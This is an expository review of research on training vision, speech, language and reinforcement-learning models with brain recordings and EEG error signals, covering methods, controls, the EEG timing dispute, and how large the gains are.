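Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, had already studied learning with privileged information, which is extra information that a teacher provides only during training. An ordinary training example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and a label, and privileged information $x^*$ makes it a triple $(x, x^*, y)$. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, give the example of a biopsy image $x$, an oncologist's written report $x^*$ and a diagnosis $y$. After training, the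 program must diagnose from the image alone, but the reports may help it learn which features of the image matter. In brain imitation learning, the privileged information is the brain recording.

In the theory that Lopez-Paz and colleagues use, the guaranteed error for $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ on a hard problem and $1/n$ on an easy one. Ignoring constants, a learner at the faster rate needs 1,000 examples to reach the same guaranteed error as a learner at the slower rate with a million. A teacher can move the student towards the faster rate, but only if the teacher's own rule is simple, accurate and easy for the student to learn from the ordinary input. A brain recording may not meet those conditions.

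Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analysed where the benefit comes from in a simplified case where all relationships are linear. The brain responds to only some features of the input, and the task depends on nearly the same ones, so the learner can use the recordings to tell which features to ignore. They found that, with plenty of data, this accounts for all of the benefit, and brain data doesn't help with the features the brain responds to. A learner with enough labels can work out what to ignore without brain data, so the percentage of labels saved shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows.

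### Delay and differences between people

Because blood oxygen changes slowly, an fMRI image reflects roughly the last ten seconds of brain activity. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) used images taken every two seconds and paired each one with the preceding ten seconds of audio. This matches each image to the sounds that influenced it, but it can't separate the brain's responses to sounds that are close together in time. An fMRI loss therefore presumably helps a speech model learn what a passage is about more than how one syllable differs from the next.

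People's brains also differ in size and layout, so voxel 500 in one person doesn't correspond to voxel 500 in another. In the 2024 study, Moussa and colleagues trained a separate model for each volunteer. Moussa and Toneva instead projected three volunteers' recordings onto a standard map of the cortex and trained one model to predict them all. They trained the model on each person's response to a clip in turn, which worked better than averaging the three responses, possibly because averaging discards what is distinctive about each person.

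Similarity tables avoid much of this problem because they compare stimuli rather than locations. Li and colleagues could therefore average the tables from eight recording sessions. Their tables for the same pictures were quite stable across mice and days.

### Noise

Brains respond differently to the same stimulus each time, and instruments add errors of their own. Suppose that the stimulus accounts for a fifth of the variance in a voxel's response, so that its single-trial reliability is 0.2. Averaging repeated responses leaves the stimulus-driven part unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by the number of repeats. After ten repeats, the noise variance has fallen from 0.8 to 0.08, and the reliability is

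$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.08} \approx 0.71$

In general, if one trial has reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ trials has reliability

$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$

provided that the noise is independent from one repeat to the next. A bored or sleepy volunteer would violate that assumption.

Reliability sets the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much repeated recordings differ. In this example, even a perfect model could explain only 20 per cent of the variance in single trials, but 71 per cent in the ten-trial average. If the score is a correlation, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, about 0.45 for single trials and 0.85 for the average. A correlation of 0.3 with single trials would be two-thirds of the ceiling.

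Lewis and colleagues give a range of roughly 20 to 60 per cent of single-trial variance for recent fMRI studies of vision, so 0.2 is at the low end. At 0.6, ten repeats would raise reliability to 0.94.

But repeating pictures leaves time for fewer different ones, and a network usually benefits from variety. A researcher could show 5,000 pictures once in the time it takes to show 500 pictures ten times each. Li and colleagues showed most pictures once and only 100 of them ten times. They used the repeated pictures to measure each neuron's reliability and gave unreliable neurons less weight. Moussa and colleagues used repeated stories to estimate each voxel's noise ceiling, and discarded voxels whose ceiling was below 0.4.

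Li and colleagues also cleaned the data with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what the subject sees, hears or does. They trained a small network to predict the activity of the mouse neurons from the picture, the animal's pupils and its running speed, then used the predictions in place of the recordings. Similarities from single trials had a correlation of 0.39 with those from averaged repeats, while similarities from the encoding model reached 0.73. Training on the raw recordings did not give the same improvement in recognising noisy pictures. But using the encoding model means that the training signal came directly from another artificial network, whose design may have contributed something that wasn't in the mice's brain activity.

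### Learning from many brains

Gwern's meta-learning scheme, in which one starting network learns to adapt quickly to anyone's recordings, follows a method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Many people look at the same pictures while researchers record their brains. The computer then takes one person's recordings, trains the starting network to match them, uses the result to adjust the starting network, and moves on to the next person. In the standard form of MAML, if $L_s$ is the brain loss for person $s$, a single step of adaptation gives

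$\theta_s = \theta - \eta\nabla L_s(\theta)$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training then looks for the starting parameters $\theta$ that make the total of $L_s(\theta_s)$ as small as possible, usually measured on further recordings from the same people. The starting network need not match anyone well, as long as it matches each person well after adapting. Training on everyone's pooled data can do worse because, as *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for EEG Motor Imagery Decoding in Brain-Computer-Interfacing* (2021) explains, the adjustments for different people partly cancel out.

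Parts of this now exist. That paper applied MAML to recognising imagined movements from EEG, treating each person as a separate problem. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) describes a network that predicts a new person's responses to pictures from a small set of examples, without further training. Moussa and Toneva's shared speech model matched the original model's accuracy at predicting a new person's brain activity with a fifth as much fMRI data from that person. But Gwern wanted to predict or decode new brains only as a means to a better image network.

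### What a convincing experiment has to rule out

A network can improve after brain training without learning anything from the brain, because almost any extra penalty can stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, an effect called regularisation. In the model by Lewis and colleagues, even recordings completely unrelated to the task give a small benefit.

The first control is to shuffle the recordings, so that each stimulus is paired with the response to a different one. Li and colleagues found that a shuffled similarity table also made their network more resistant to noise, though less so than the real one. The similarities measured in mice therefore account for only part of the improvement. Moussa and colleagues shuffled their fMRI data in blocks, which breaks the match with the audio but keeps much of the signal's slow change over time.

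The second is an equally strong penalty without brain data. Aquino and colleagues substituted random noise, which did worse than brain data, but they acknowledge that noise with the same statistics as the recordings would be a better test. Kapitonova and Ball tested more substitutes, including smooth random signals with the same pattern of variance as the cortex, artificial spikes, a hand-designed code for direction, and the monkeys' recorded arm movements. They tried 40 values of $\alpha$ for each, so that the brain data didn't win merely because they had tuned it more carefully. The arm movements are the most demanding comparison, because a camera can record them and is much cheaper than an implant.

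The third control is to spend the same budget on ordinary data, and none of these four experiments includes it. Lewis and colleagues offer a way to make the comparison by counting how many extra labelled examples a network trained without brain data would need to match the error of one trained with it. In their simulation of fMRI, it was not worth collecting any brain data once a brain sample cost 20 times as much as a label, even though they had chosen conditions that favoured brain data. The comparison is more favourable to brain data where labels are expensive.

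## Does training on brain recordings improve models of vision and language?

Training on brain recordings has produced small improvements in small models. Some image networks became harder to fool, and some speech models did better on a range of tests. Shuffled recordings usually help less or not at all, so the models seem to learn something from the brains. But cheaper training signals often work about as well. The models in the experiments below also have at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems.

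### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

In the broadest recent test in vision, training on brain data made image networks slightly worse at their main task. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) started with networks already trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each network on one of six sets of recordings. One set came from electrodes in the visual cortex of two macaques, and the others came from people in fMRI, EEG and MEG experiments.

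The brain loss was the squared error in predicting the recordings. Gokce and colleagues first fitted the weights that translate network activity into brain activity, then froze them so that only changes to the network could reduce this loss. They alternated batches of brain data with batches of labelled photographs to preserve the network's performance on its original task.

The researchers' main network, a small vision transformer, improved its average score for predicting brain activity from 0.529 to 0.535, where 1 is the best that noise in the recordings allows. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent, or 14 more mistakes per thousand photographs. Accuracy fell with all six sets of recordings, and four other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the recordings, the network became much worse at predicting brain activity. This means it had learned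 something about brains from the real recordings, though what it learned didn't help it recognise photographs.

This is a fairly harsh test. The networks had already learned from more than a million labelled photographs, and the researchers chose training settings to improve predictions of brain activity rather than accuracy. They also measured accuracy only on standard photographs, so they could have missed an improvement on distorted ones.

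When Gokce and colleagues made a network more brain-like, its accuracy went down. The result is still important because one might have expected the opposite. Among networks trained only on photographs, the more accurate ones also tend to predict brain activity better. Gokce and colleagues found correlations of about 0.7 between the two, even after they excluded networks with less than 40 per cent accuracy.

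Some earlier experiments with weaker networks did improve accuracy. Fong, Scheirer and Cox used one volunteer's fMRI responses to decide how much each training photograph should count. They got larger gains with simple hand-designed image features than with features from a neural network.

In *Improved Object Recognition Using Neural Networks Trained to Mimic the Brain's Statistical Properties*, Federer and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify pictures while matching the similarities between responses in monkey visual cortex. In both a small and a larger design, the networks became modestly more accurate and were less affected by wrong labels in the training data. But randomised data with the same statistical properties as the recordings also improved accuracy. The improvement therefore didn't depend on how the monkey's neurons had responded to particular pictures, and much of it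 could be achieved without recording from a monkey.

### Noisy and deliberately altered pictures

Robustness is a more promising goal than ordinary accuracy. People can recognise a dog in a grainy photograph that an image network may misclassify. Networks are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, designed to make the network misclassify it. If brains represent pictures in a way that resists such changes, training a network on brain recordings might make it more robust too.

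The 2019 mouse experiment by Li, Brendel and colleagues supported this idea. Their network kept its accuracy on clean pictures, did better than the comparison networks on noisy ones, and was more resistant to adversarial attacks. Shuffled mouse data gave only part of this benefit. The rest is surprising because the network was sorting pictures into categories such as ships and lorries, in which mice have no obvious expertise. The useful information was presumably about edges and textures.

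In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network both to classify images and to predict activity in the macaque primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. The network became more robust to image distortions absent from its training. Its robustness came close to that of a comparison network with some parts trained directly on noisy images.

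An engineer who expects noisy pictures has little reason to record from a monkey, because a computer can easily add noise to a million photographs. But the brain-trained network didn't need anyone to anticipate the distortions. Brain data would be most valuable against distortions nobody had thought to simulate, which the standard tests don't include.

Dapello and colleagues (*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, 2022) worked with a later stage of visual processing, the inferior temporal cortex, whose activity predicts which objects a primate will recognise. They recorded from electrodes in six macaques and fine-tuned a network to match the recordings while still classifying objects. They trained many versions of the network and compared them with recordings from animals left out of training. The versions that best matched these recordings also made more human-like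 mistakes and resisted adversarial attacks better.

The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style but not to kinds of objects missing from the recordings, so the network hadn't learned a general way of seeing. Getting the same benefit for a thousand categories might require recordings that cover all of them.

*Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models with human EEG* (2024) later used recordings from electrodes on people's scalps instead of implants in monkeys. EEG is far easier to collect than recordings from inside a monkey's brain, so even a limited gain is of some interest. The standard defence, adversarial training, is easier still, because engineers generate adversarial pictures by computer and add them to the training set.

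Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes networks more brain-like, as we might expect if robustness came from resembling a brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from two later visual areas of macaques. These networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, and they had become less similar to the ordinary networks. Gokce and colleagues, using a different measure, found that one adversarially trained network predicted brain activity better than its ordinary version, especially in early visual areas and in EEG. Perhaps robust networks resemble the early stages of vision but not the later ones. In any case, a network can become robust without becoming more like the brain area that Dapello and colleagues trained their networks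 to imitate.

There is also some doubt about how robust the monkey inferior temporal cortex is. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo et al., 2022) compared trained networks with neurons in that area. If the title's suggestion is right, adversarially trained networks have little robustness left to learn from those neurons.

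Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, objected that the robustness of individual neurons doesn't determine the robustness of the whole system. The cortex may spread information across a large population of neurons, so that a small sample misses much of it. This is a good defence of primate vision, but it poses a problem for training networks on recordings, which also capture only a small sample. Lonnqvist and colleagues called for much larger recordings.

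### The EEG result that depended on timing

The best-known dispute in this field began with *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (Spampinato et al., 2016). Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people who looked at 2,000 photographs from 40 categories. They trained a network to identify a photograph's category from half a second of EEG, and it was right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. They then trained an image network to predict the EEG features from the photograph, and used the predicted features to classify new photographs. A computer seemed to have learned to see by using features from the human brain.

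The volunteers saw all 50 photographs of each category in a single 25-second block. The researchers divided the recordings from each block between the training set and the test set. This is a problem because EEG drifts slowly, for instance when electrodes shift or a volunteer gets tired, so recordings taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at.

If the dogs appeared in the third minute and the pianos in the seventh, a network could score very well without detecting any response to dogs. It could learn what the EEG looked like in the third minute, recognise the same drift in a test recording, and label that recording "dog".

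Ren Li and colleagues (not the group behind the mouse study) tested this explanation in *Training on the test set* (2018). They couldn't reproduce the high accuracy when they showed pictures from different categories in rapid succession. When no test recording came from a block used in training, accuracy fell to chance. They also gave each block an arbitrary label unrelated to its pictures, and the network identified these labels almost perfectly, which it could only have done from the timing of the recordings.

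Two further findings supported the same conclusion. The original result didn't depend on how the EEG signal changed during each recording, although a real response to a picture unfolds over time. And the problem was worse because the original researchers hadn't filtered out the slowest parts of the signal, which contain the drift.

The same flaw undermines the image network. If each category has its own block, and each block has its own drift, the EEG features act as category labels. Training an image network to predict them is much like ordinary supervised learning on the labels. The image network can therefore classify photographs well even if the EEG contains no information about how people see them.

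Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They defended blocks as a way to get a stronger signal from noisy recordings. They argued that the critics' rapid presentation suppressed the brain responses a classifier needs and maximised the effect of timing. When they ran their own rapid experiment and labelled the pictures by block, timing inflated accuracy by less than 10 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the critics' version. They blamed the difference on the critics' experimental design and analysis.

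The reply may show that the size of the problem varies between experiments. It is much less convincing as a defence of the original 83 per cent, because that experiment had no way to separate category from time. Showing the categories in random order solves this directly. Ahmed and colleagues (2021) did this in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, where they presented each of 40 categories 1,000 times to one person. Their classifiers did only marginally better than chance, despite having 20 times as much data as the original experiments. EEG contains some information about what a person is looking at, but the 83 per cent result is not good evidence for training image networks on it.

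Most of the other experiments in this section are less prone to this error, because they test the trained model on pictures, speech or text for which there are no brain recordings. Electrode drift can't help a network recognise a noisy photograph unless the drift revealed image labels during training.

### Language models

For text, the most extensive test is *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026), which used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The brain data were fMRI recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 stories from a radio programme, *The Moth Radio Hour*. This is a small amount of data, with 1,211 images from each *Harry Potter* reader and 4,028 from each *Moth* reader.

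They made three versions of each model, and all three also practised predicting words in the stories:

- The tuned version learned to predict the fMRI recordings.
- The misaligned version learned to get rid of the information in its internal activity that helped to predict the recordings. To do this, the researchers reversed the gradient of the brain loss.
- The control version had the same reversed training, but with the fMRI images in shuffled order.

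They then used more than 200 datasets to test what information about language the models encoded. A typical test is whether a simple classifier can use a model's internal activity to identify "the cucumber were hurled" as ungrammatical.

The misaligned versions of BERT and Llama did worse than the controls with both sets of stories, even though they predicted words about as well. GPT-2 showed a similar trend with *Harry Potter*, just short of statistical significance, and no consistent effect with the *Moth* stories. Merlin and Toneva concluded that resembling the brain is necessary for linguistic competence.

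A simpler explanation is that the model loses information about grammar and meaning. A reader's brain responds to both, so a model that loses whatever predicts those responses presumably loses some of that information too, and then does worse on tests of it. The experiment shows that language models and brains represent some of the same things, but not that a model can learn anything from brain recordings that it couldn't learn from text.

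The tuned versions, which bear more directly on that question, beat the controls in all six combinations of model and story set. This comparison may overstate the benefit of tuning, because the controls had gone through reversed training, which could have damaged them even with shuffled recordings. A fairer control would have been trained to predict the shuffled recordings in the normal way.

The tuned models were significantly better overall than the original models in four of the six combinations. However, the tuned models had also had extra training on the text of the stories. Comparing them with a model trained on the stories without the brain loss would show how much of the gain came from the text. The scores also count how often one model reliably beats another, regardless of the margin, so many tiny improvements would produce a high score.

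Even so, this is progress since the first experiment of this kind. In that experiment, *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. BERT became better at predicting brain activity, and what it had learned carried over from one reader to another. Its performance on language tasks neither suffered nor clearly improved.

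*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brain recordings from bilingual people reading stories could improve a model in several languages at once. Merlin and Toneva cite the paper as evidence that brain data can improve a language model's performance on other tasks.

### Speech models

The strongest positive results are for speech. Speech models that learn from audio alone tend to represent how words sound better than what they mean. For example, they represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god". Brain recordings might help them learn meaning, because much of a listener's cortex responds to it.

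Moussa and colleagues introduced the term "brain-tuning" for their method of training speech models on fMRI. They trained three models, each with about 90 million parameters, on recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They have the best controls in this part of the field because they also trained models on several other targets in place of the fMRI recordings. For two of those targets, the results cover only one of the three models.

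| What the speech model learned to predict | Performance on six speech tasks |
|---|---|
| fMRI recordings of people hearing the same audio | Better than the original model on every task except emotion recognition |
| The same recordings in shuffled blocks | Generally worse than the original |
| Internal activity of a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but generally behind fMRI |
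| Missing parts of the story audio, as in its original training | About the same as the original |
| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters | Slightly ahead of fMRI on the two tasks where fMRI helped most |

The gains over shuffled recordings and over the story audio show that the match between brain and sound matters. They are also impressive given that 6.4 hours of data is less than 0.7 per cent of the 960 hours of audio that two of the models originally learned from. For one of those models, a few more hours of audio made no difference unless they were paired with brain recordings.

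The last row weakens the case for brain data the most. A text model also encodes what words mean, and researchers can use that information without a scanner. They need only a transcript of the stories and a model that anyone can download.

Moussa and Toneva confirmed this with more data. They trained on fMRI recordings from three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories, and tested the model on the two tasks that had benefited most. The gains grew with the amount of brain data, and brain-tuning never made the model worse than the original. With all 48 or so hours of recordings, the model did about as well as one trained on the activity of Llama 2. That is a respectable result given how blurred fMRI is, but anyone who only wants a better speech model could get about the same improvement from Llama 2 without brain recordings.

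It is also unclear whether the two tasks test understanding. In one, the model identifies which speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it sorts sentences into three groups: those chosen to reveal a speaker's dialect, those that pack in many combinations of sounds, and more natural ones. Moussa and colleagues treat both tasks as partly about meaning because training on text models improved performance on them, but text models could have helped in other ways, such as by providing information about which words were present.

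A more convincing task is matching a spoken request to an action, such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to "set alarm". Brain-tuning improved performance on this too. It also made the models' later layers group words by sound somewhat less. The improvements for one model, Whisper, call for more caution because the researchers used only its first half, which often did little better than guessing before brain-tuning and so had plenty of room to improve.

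### Do the gains last as models grow?

Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning improved larger speech models less than smaller ones when the amount of brain data stayed the same. A brain-tuned model with 90 million parameters came close to an ordinary one with 320 million, both on speech tasks and in predicting brain activity. By this rough comparison, brain-tuning helped nearly as much as making the model three and a half times larger. If the larger model already exists, most engineers would use it instead.

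In vision, however, the largest network that Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned, with about 300 million parameters, improved slightly more at predicting brain activity than the smallest one did. So size alone doesn't stop a network from getting better at this. But the largest network still became less accurate on photographs.

In Merlin and Toneva's text experiments, Llama, the largest of the three models, was the only one whose tuned version significantly beat the original with both sets of stories. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when they differ in design as well as size. Even Llama, with a billion parameters, is small for a language model today.

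More brain data might restore the gains in larger models, since Moussa and Toneva found that performance was still improving as they added recordings. But good data are scarce, particularly for smaller brain regions. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) describes an attempt to tune an audio and video model on recordings of people watching the sitcom *Friends*, using a region involved in understanding other people. The researchers had hoped to keep only voxels that met the 0.4 reliability threshold used in the speech work, but for some viewers, no voxel in the region passed a threshold even slightly above 0.25. They used 0.25 instead, which left 100 to 700 voxels per person, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 in the first speech experiments.

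The largest models may also have little to gain from brain recordings. Brain recordings and Llama 2 could both improve a small speech model because both contained information about meaning that the speech model lacked. But a leading language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and many such models learn from images and sound too. Of the studies covered here, Merlin and Toneva's work with Llama comes closest to testing this, but it lacks a control that would be easy to run, which is training the same model on the same stories without the brain data.

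## Can brain signals teach an agent to make decisions and act?

Brain signals have helped train a few small agents, nearly all of them in simulations or simple games. Some researchers train an agent's internal activity to resemble that of a brain doing the same task, much as in the vision and speech experiments. Others use a person's brain response to the agent as its reward. Using brain signals as rewards seems more promising, because a computer often can't determine whether people would approve of what an agent did. In the experiments so far, however, a computer usually could have determined this without brain signals.

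### A memory game taught by neurons

In their Brain2Model experiments, Aquino and colleagues used brain recordings to train a network on a simple memory game. The player sees a sequence of objects and has to accept the current target and reject everything else. If the targets are a vase and a flower, the player accepts the first vase, then the next flower, then the next vase, and so on. A third object is always a distractor.

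Six people with epilepsy played the game in 17 sessions. They already had electrodes in their brains to monitor seizures before surgery, and these picked up 371 neurons, mostly in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the cingulate cortex, which helps to control behaviour. Training then went as follows:

1. The researchers compressed the recordings to seven numbers for each moment. They chose seven because the smallest session had only seven neurons.
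2. They gave a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, the same sequences of objects that the patients had seen, 6,800 steps in all.
3. The network had a layer of seven units just before its answer. A contrastive loss matched the state of this layer to the patients' brain state at the same step.
4. The researchers tried ten values of $\alpha$, the weight of the brain loss, from 0.02 to 0.20, as well as zero, and trained ten networks with each.

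Without brain data, the networks got 96.7 per cent of steps right in new sequences. With $\alpha$ at 0.02, they got 98.7 per cent right. The networks learned faster at every $\alpha$ above zero, but Aquino and colleagues report significantly higher final accuracy only at 0.02. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the networks did worse than with no extra signal.

It is hard to tell what the neurons contributed. The compression program used the time elapsed within each step as a guide, so the seven numbers may partly track elapsed time. A control that replaced the neurons with a clock signal would test this.

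The game's rules are also simple enough for a computer to generate as many correct examples as needed, and Aquino and colleagues generated 26,000 steps this way for testing. They didn't check whether adding a few thousand more of these steps to the training set would have helped as much as the recordings did.

### A scene model that doesn't drive yet

In their second experiment, Aquino and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that a driving agent might use, but they didn't train an agent. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds an approximation of the image from the list. An agent could learn to steer from the list instead of the much larger image.

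Nine volunteers wearing EEG caps drove a virtual car through a city in varying fog and lost part of a cash bonus whenever they crashed. This produced about 4.6 hours of driving, or 133,120 video frames with matching EEG. The network learned to rebuild 12,000 images from a different driving simulator. At the same time, a brain loss pulled the list of numbers it produced for each of the volunteers' scenes towards the matching EEG. The brain loss was squared-error rather than contrastive.

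The average error in rebuilding new images fell from 0.080 without EEG to 0.071 with EEG at the best weight, a drop of about 11 per cent. Seven of the ten weights gave a significant improvement, so this result depends less on the choice of $\alpha$ than the memory game result does. The averages leave out the five training runs that became unstable.

A lower error in rebuilding images might not lead to better driving. The sky fills far more of an image than a distant pedestrian does, so a network can reduce its error without keeping more of what a driver needs. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit for reinforcement-learning agents. In the later conference version, *Brain2Model Learning*, they call the work a proof of concept and claim that networks with brain guidance can learn faster, become more accurate, or both.

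### Reading an objection from the scalp

When a person sees an agent make a mistake, their EEG shows a brief, characteristic dip called an error-related potential. It also occurs for errors that people hear or feel. It requires no deliberate response, so in principle an agent could learn from somebody who is only watching.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded five volunteers as they watched an agent play three simple grid games, including one where it had to find its way through a maze. The agent moved every 1.5 seconds. To decode each reaction, a computer filtered the EEG and compared the 800 milliseconds after a move with the 200 milliseconds before it. It averaged the labelled examples to get typical responses to correct moves and to errors, then combined the electrode signals in the way that made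 these responses stand out most. A classifier used the result to classify each new reaction as an objection or not.

The decoder has to be trained on labelled examples of good and bad moves. If these come from the task the agent is supposed to learn, somebody already knows the right moves and the EEG is redundant. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on one game and used it on another without retraining. This worked because the brain responds to different errors in much the same way.

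They also asked online workers to judge the moves in a maze by pressing one of two keys. At one move every 1.5 seconds, even the more attentive workers correctly labelled only 74 per cent of the right moves and 53 per cent of the wrong ones. At one move every half-second, these figures fell to 56 and 22 per cent. Xu and colleagues found the EEG decoder more accurate. The comparison is somewhat biased towards EEG, because it sets volunteers in a laboratory against anonymous workers at home, but it shows that pressing a button is a poor way to give feedback on fast events.

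### What decoding mistakes do to the reward

Suppose the agent loses one point whenever the decoder detects an objection. Let $h$ be the share of wrong moves that the decoder catches and $f$ the share of correct moves that it mistakes for wrong ones. The average penalty is $h$ for a wrong move and $f$ for a correct one, so the agent learns from the difference, $h - f$. This difference is 1 for a perfect decoder and $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ for one that is right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds of move. Random mistakes therefore make the reward weaker and noisier, but the correct move still gets a higher reward on average.

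False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves. If 20 of 100 moves are wrong, this decoder catches 16 of them and also raises 16 false alarms, so half the penalties fall on good moves. Once only five moves in 100 are wrong, it catches four and raises 19 false alarms, so more than 80 per cent of the penalties fall on good moves.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because more data won't average them out. If a fast but safe movement startles people, and the decoder misclassifies their surprise as an objection, the agent will learn to avoid that movement.

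Xu and colleagues dealt with unreliable labels by fitting a model of the viewer's judgement before the agent started training. The viewer watched a set of sample games, and the model assumed that they would choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}$

where $Q(s,a)$ is how good the viewer thinks the action is and $\tau$ controls how strictly they prefer the best one. The researchers fitted $Q$ so that the probability was high for moves that drew no objection and low for moves that did, then converted $Q$ into an extra reward. Fitting one model to all the labels should limit the damage that any single wrong label can do.

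They also reduced the weight of this extra reward as training went on, to $3e^{-n/80}$ after $n$ games. The weight starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, by which time the agent is learning almost entirely from the game's own reward. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast with this method, which cut the number of human judgements needed by about 76 per cent. It also let the viewer take off the electrodes before the agent began to train.

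In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) prepared for unreliable decoding by first replacing the human viewer with a program that judged each action and gave the wrong verdict at a rate they could set. Once they found a learning algorithm that could tolerate as many mistakes as a real EEG decoder makes, they tested it with real viewers on several navigation tasks. It did better than agents rewarded only for success and agents given a more detailed reward. Navigation suits this method because an agent that rarely reaches the goal by chance gets almost no other feedback, so even unreliable hints are useful.

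### Robot arms and replayed EEG

More recent work applies the idea to a harder problem, controlling a robot arm. In a master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. At each step, a decoder estimated the probability $p$ that an EEG recording contained an error response, and the arm received a reward based on $1-p$. For most people, the decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

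In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions never succeeded at this stage, while one with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained an arm for longer on a similar task and changed the EEG reward to $0.5-p$, which is negative when an error is more likely than not. The success rate rose from 22 per cent without EEG to 37 per cent with an EEG reward weight of 0.3, then fell to 14 per cent with a weight of 0.5. The arm trained with the highest EEG reward weight also had the fewest collisions on average.

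Kim and colleagues suggest that too much noisy feedback made the arm overcautious. The form of the reward may also have contributed. An arm that hardly moves gives people little to object to, so it could collect a small reward at every step without ever touching the can. In the thesis, however, the largest of three weights (0.7) worked best, so the best weight may depend on the set-up.

A more basic problem is that nobody was watching either arm. Both experiments replayed EEG from an older dataset, in which 12 people had watched a real robot. Kim and colleagues describe feeding the recordings to the decoder in sequence, but do not explain how they matched each recording to what the simulated arm was doing. If a program selected an error recording whenever the arm went wrong, that selection required the information the EEG was meant to provide. If it played the recordings regardless of what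 the arm did, the reward carried no information about the arm's performance, and any improvement must have come from something else. Repeating the training with shuffled recordings would help to settle this.

Live feedback would also require someone to watch all 250,000 training steps, which would take more than 100 hours at the grid games' pace of one step every 1.5 seconds. The experiments with live viewers are therefore better evidence that error signals can teach an agent, even though their tasks are simpler.

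### Value signals and a driver's pulse

An error response shows that something went wrong, but an agent could learn more from a signal of how good or bad an outcome was. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, carry this kind of information. In *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*, Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty (2025) tried to read it from two macaques choosing between pairs of pictures, each of which stood for one to five drops of juice.

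A decoder used the activity of about 28 neurons per session to predict which picture the monkey would choose. It did better than chance on new trials, even after training on only about 126 trials. It also beat chance when both pictures were worth the same amount of juice, which suggests that it could detect a preference that changed from one trial to the next. On easy choices, the monkeys almost always took the larger reward, but the decoder was much less accurate than that consistency would lead one to expect.

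Rouse and colleagues trained the decoder by reinforcement learning. It took neural activity as input and earned a point whenever its prediction matched the monkey's actual choice, so the reward came from the monkey's behavior rather than its brain activity. The next step would be to reward an agent's actions with the value that the decoder reads from the brain of a monkey watching the agent. For now, the decoder needs retraining for every session because the electrodes pick up different neurons on different days.

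Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor instead used a signal from the body, the pulse in people's fingers as they drove in a simulator. They trained a network to predict changes in pulse from the view of the road, then used its predictions as an extra reward for a simulated driver, which learned faster and crashed less during training. Because the network replaces the person, the agent can practise for as long as it needs to. A change in pulse is a crude signal, but it suits driving because much of learning to drive is learning to avoid frightening situations.

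### Gaze as a cheaper signal

Eye movements are cheaper still to record, and they show which part of a scene a person is attending to. A behaviour-cloning agent normally has to infer this from the actions alone. If a player moves left to dodge a missile, the agent receives thousands of pixels and one button press, and may associate the press with something irrelevant on the screen.

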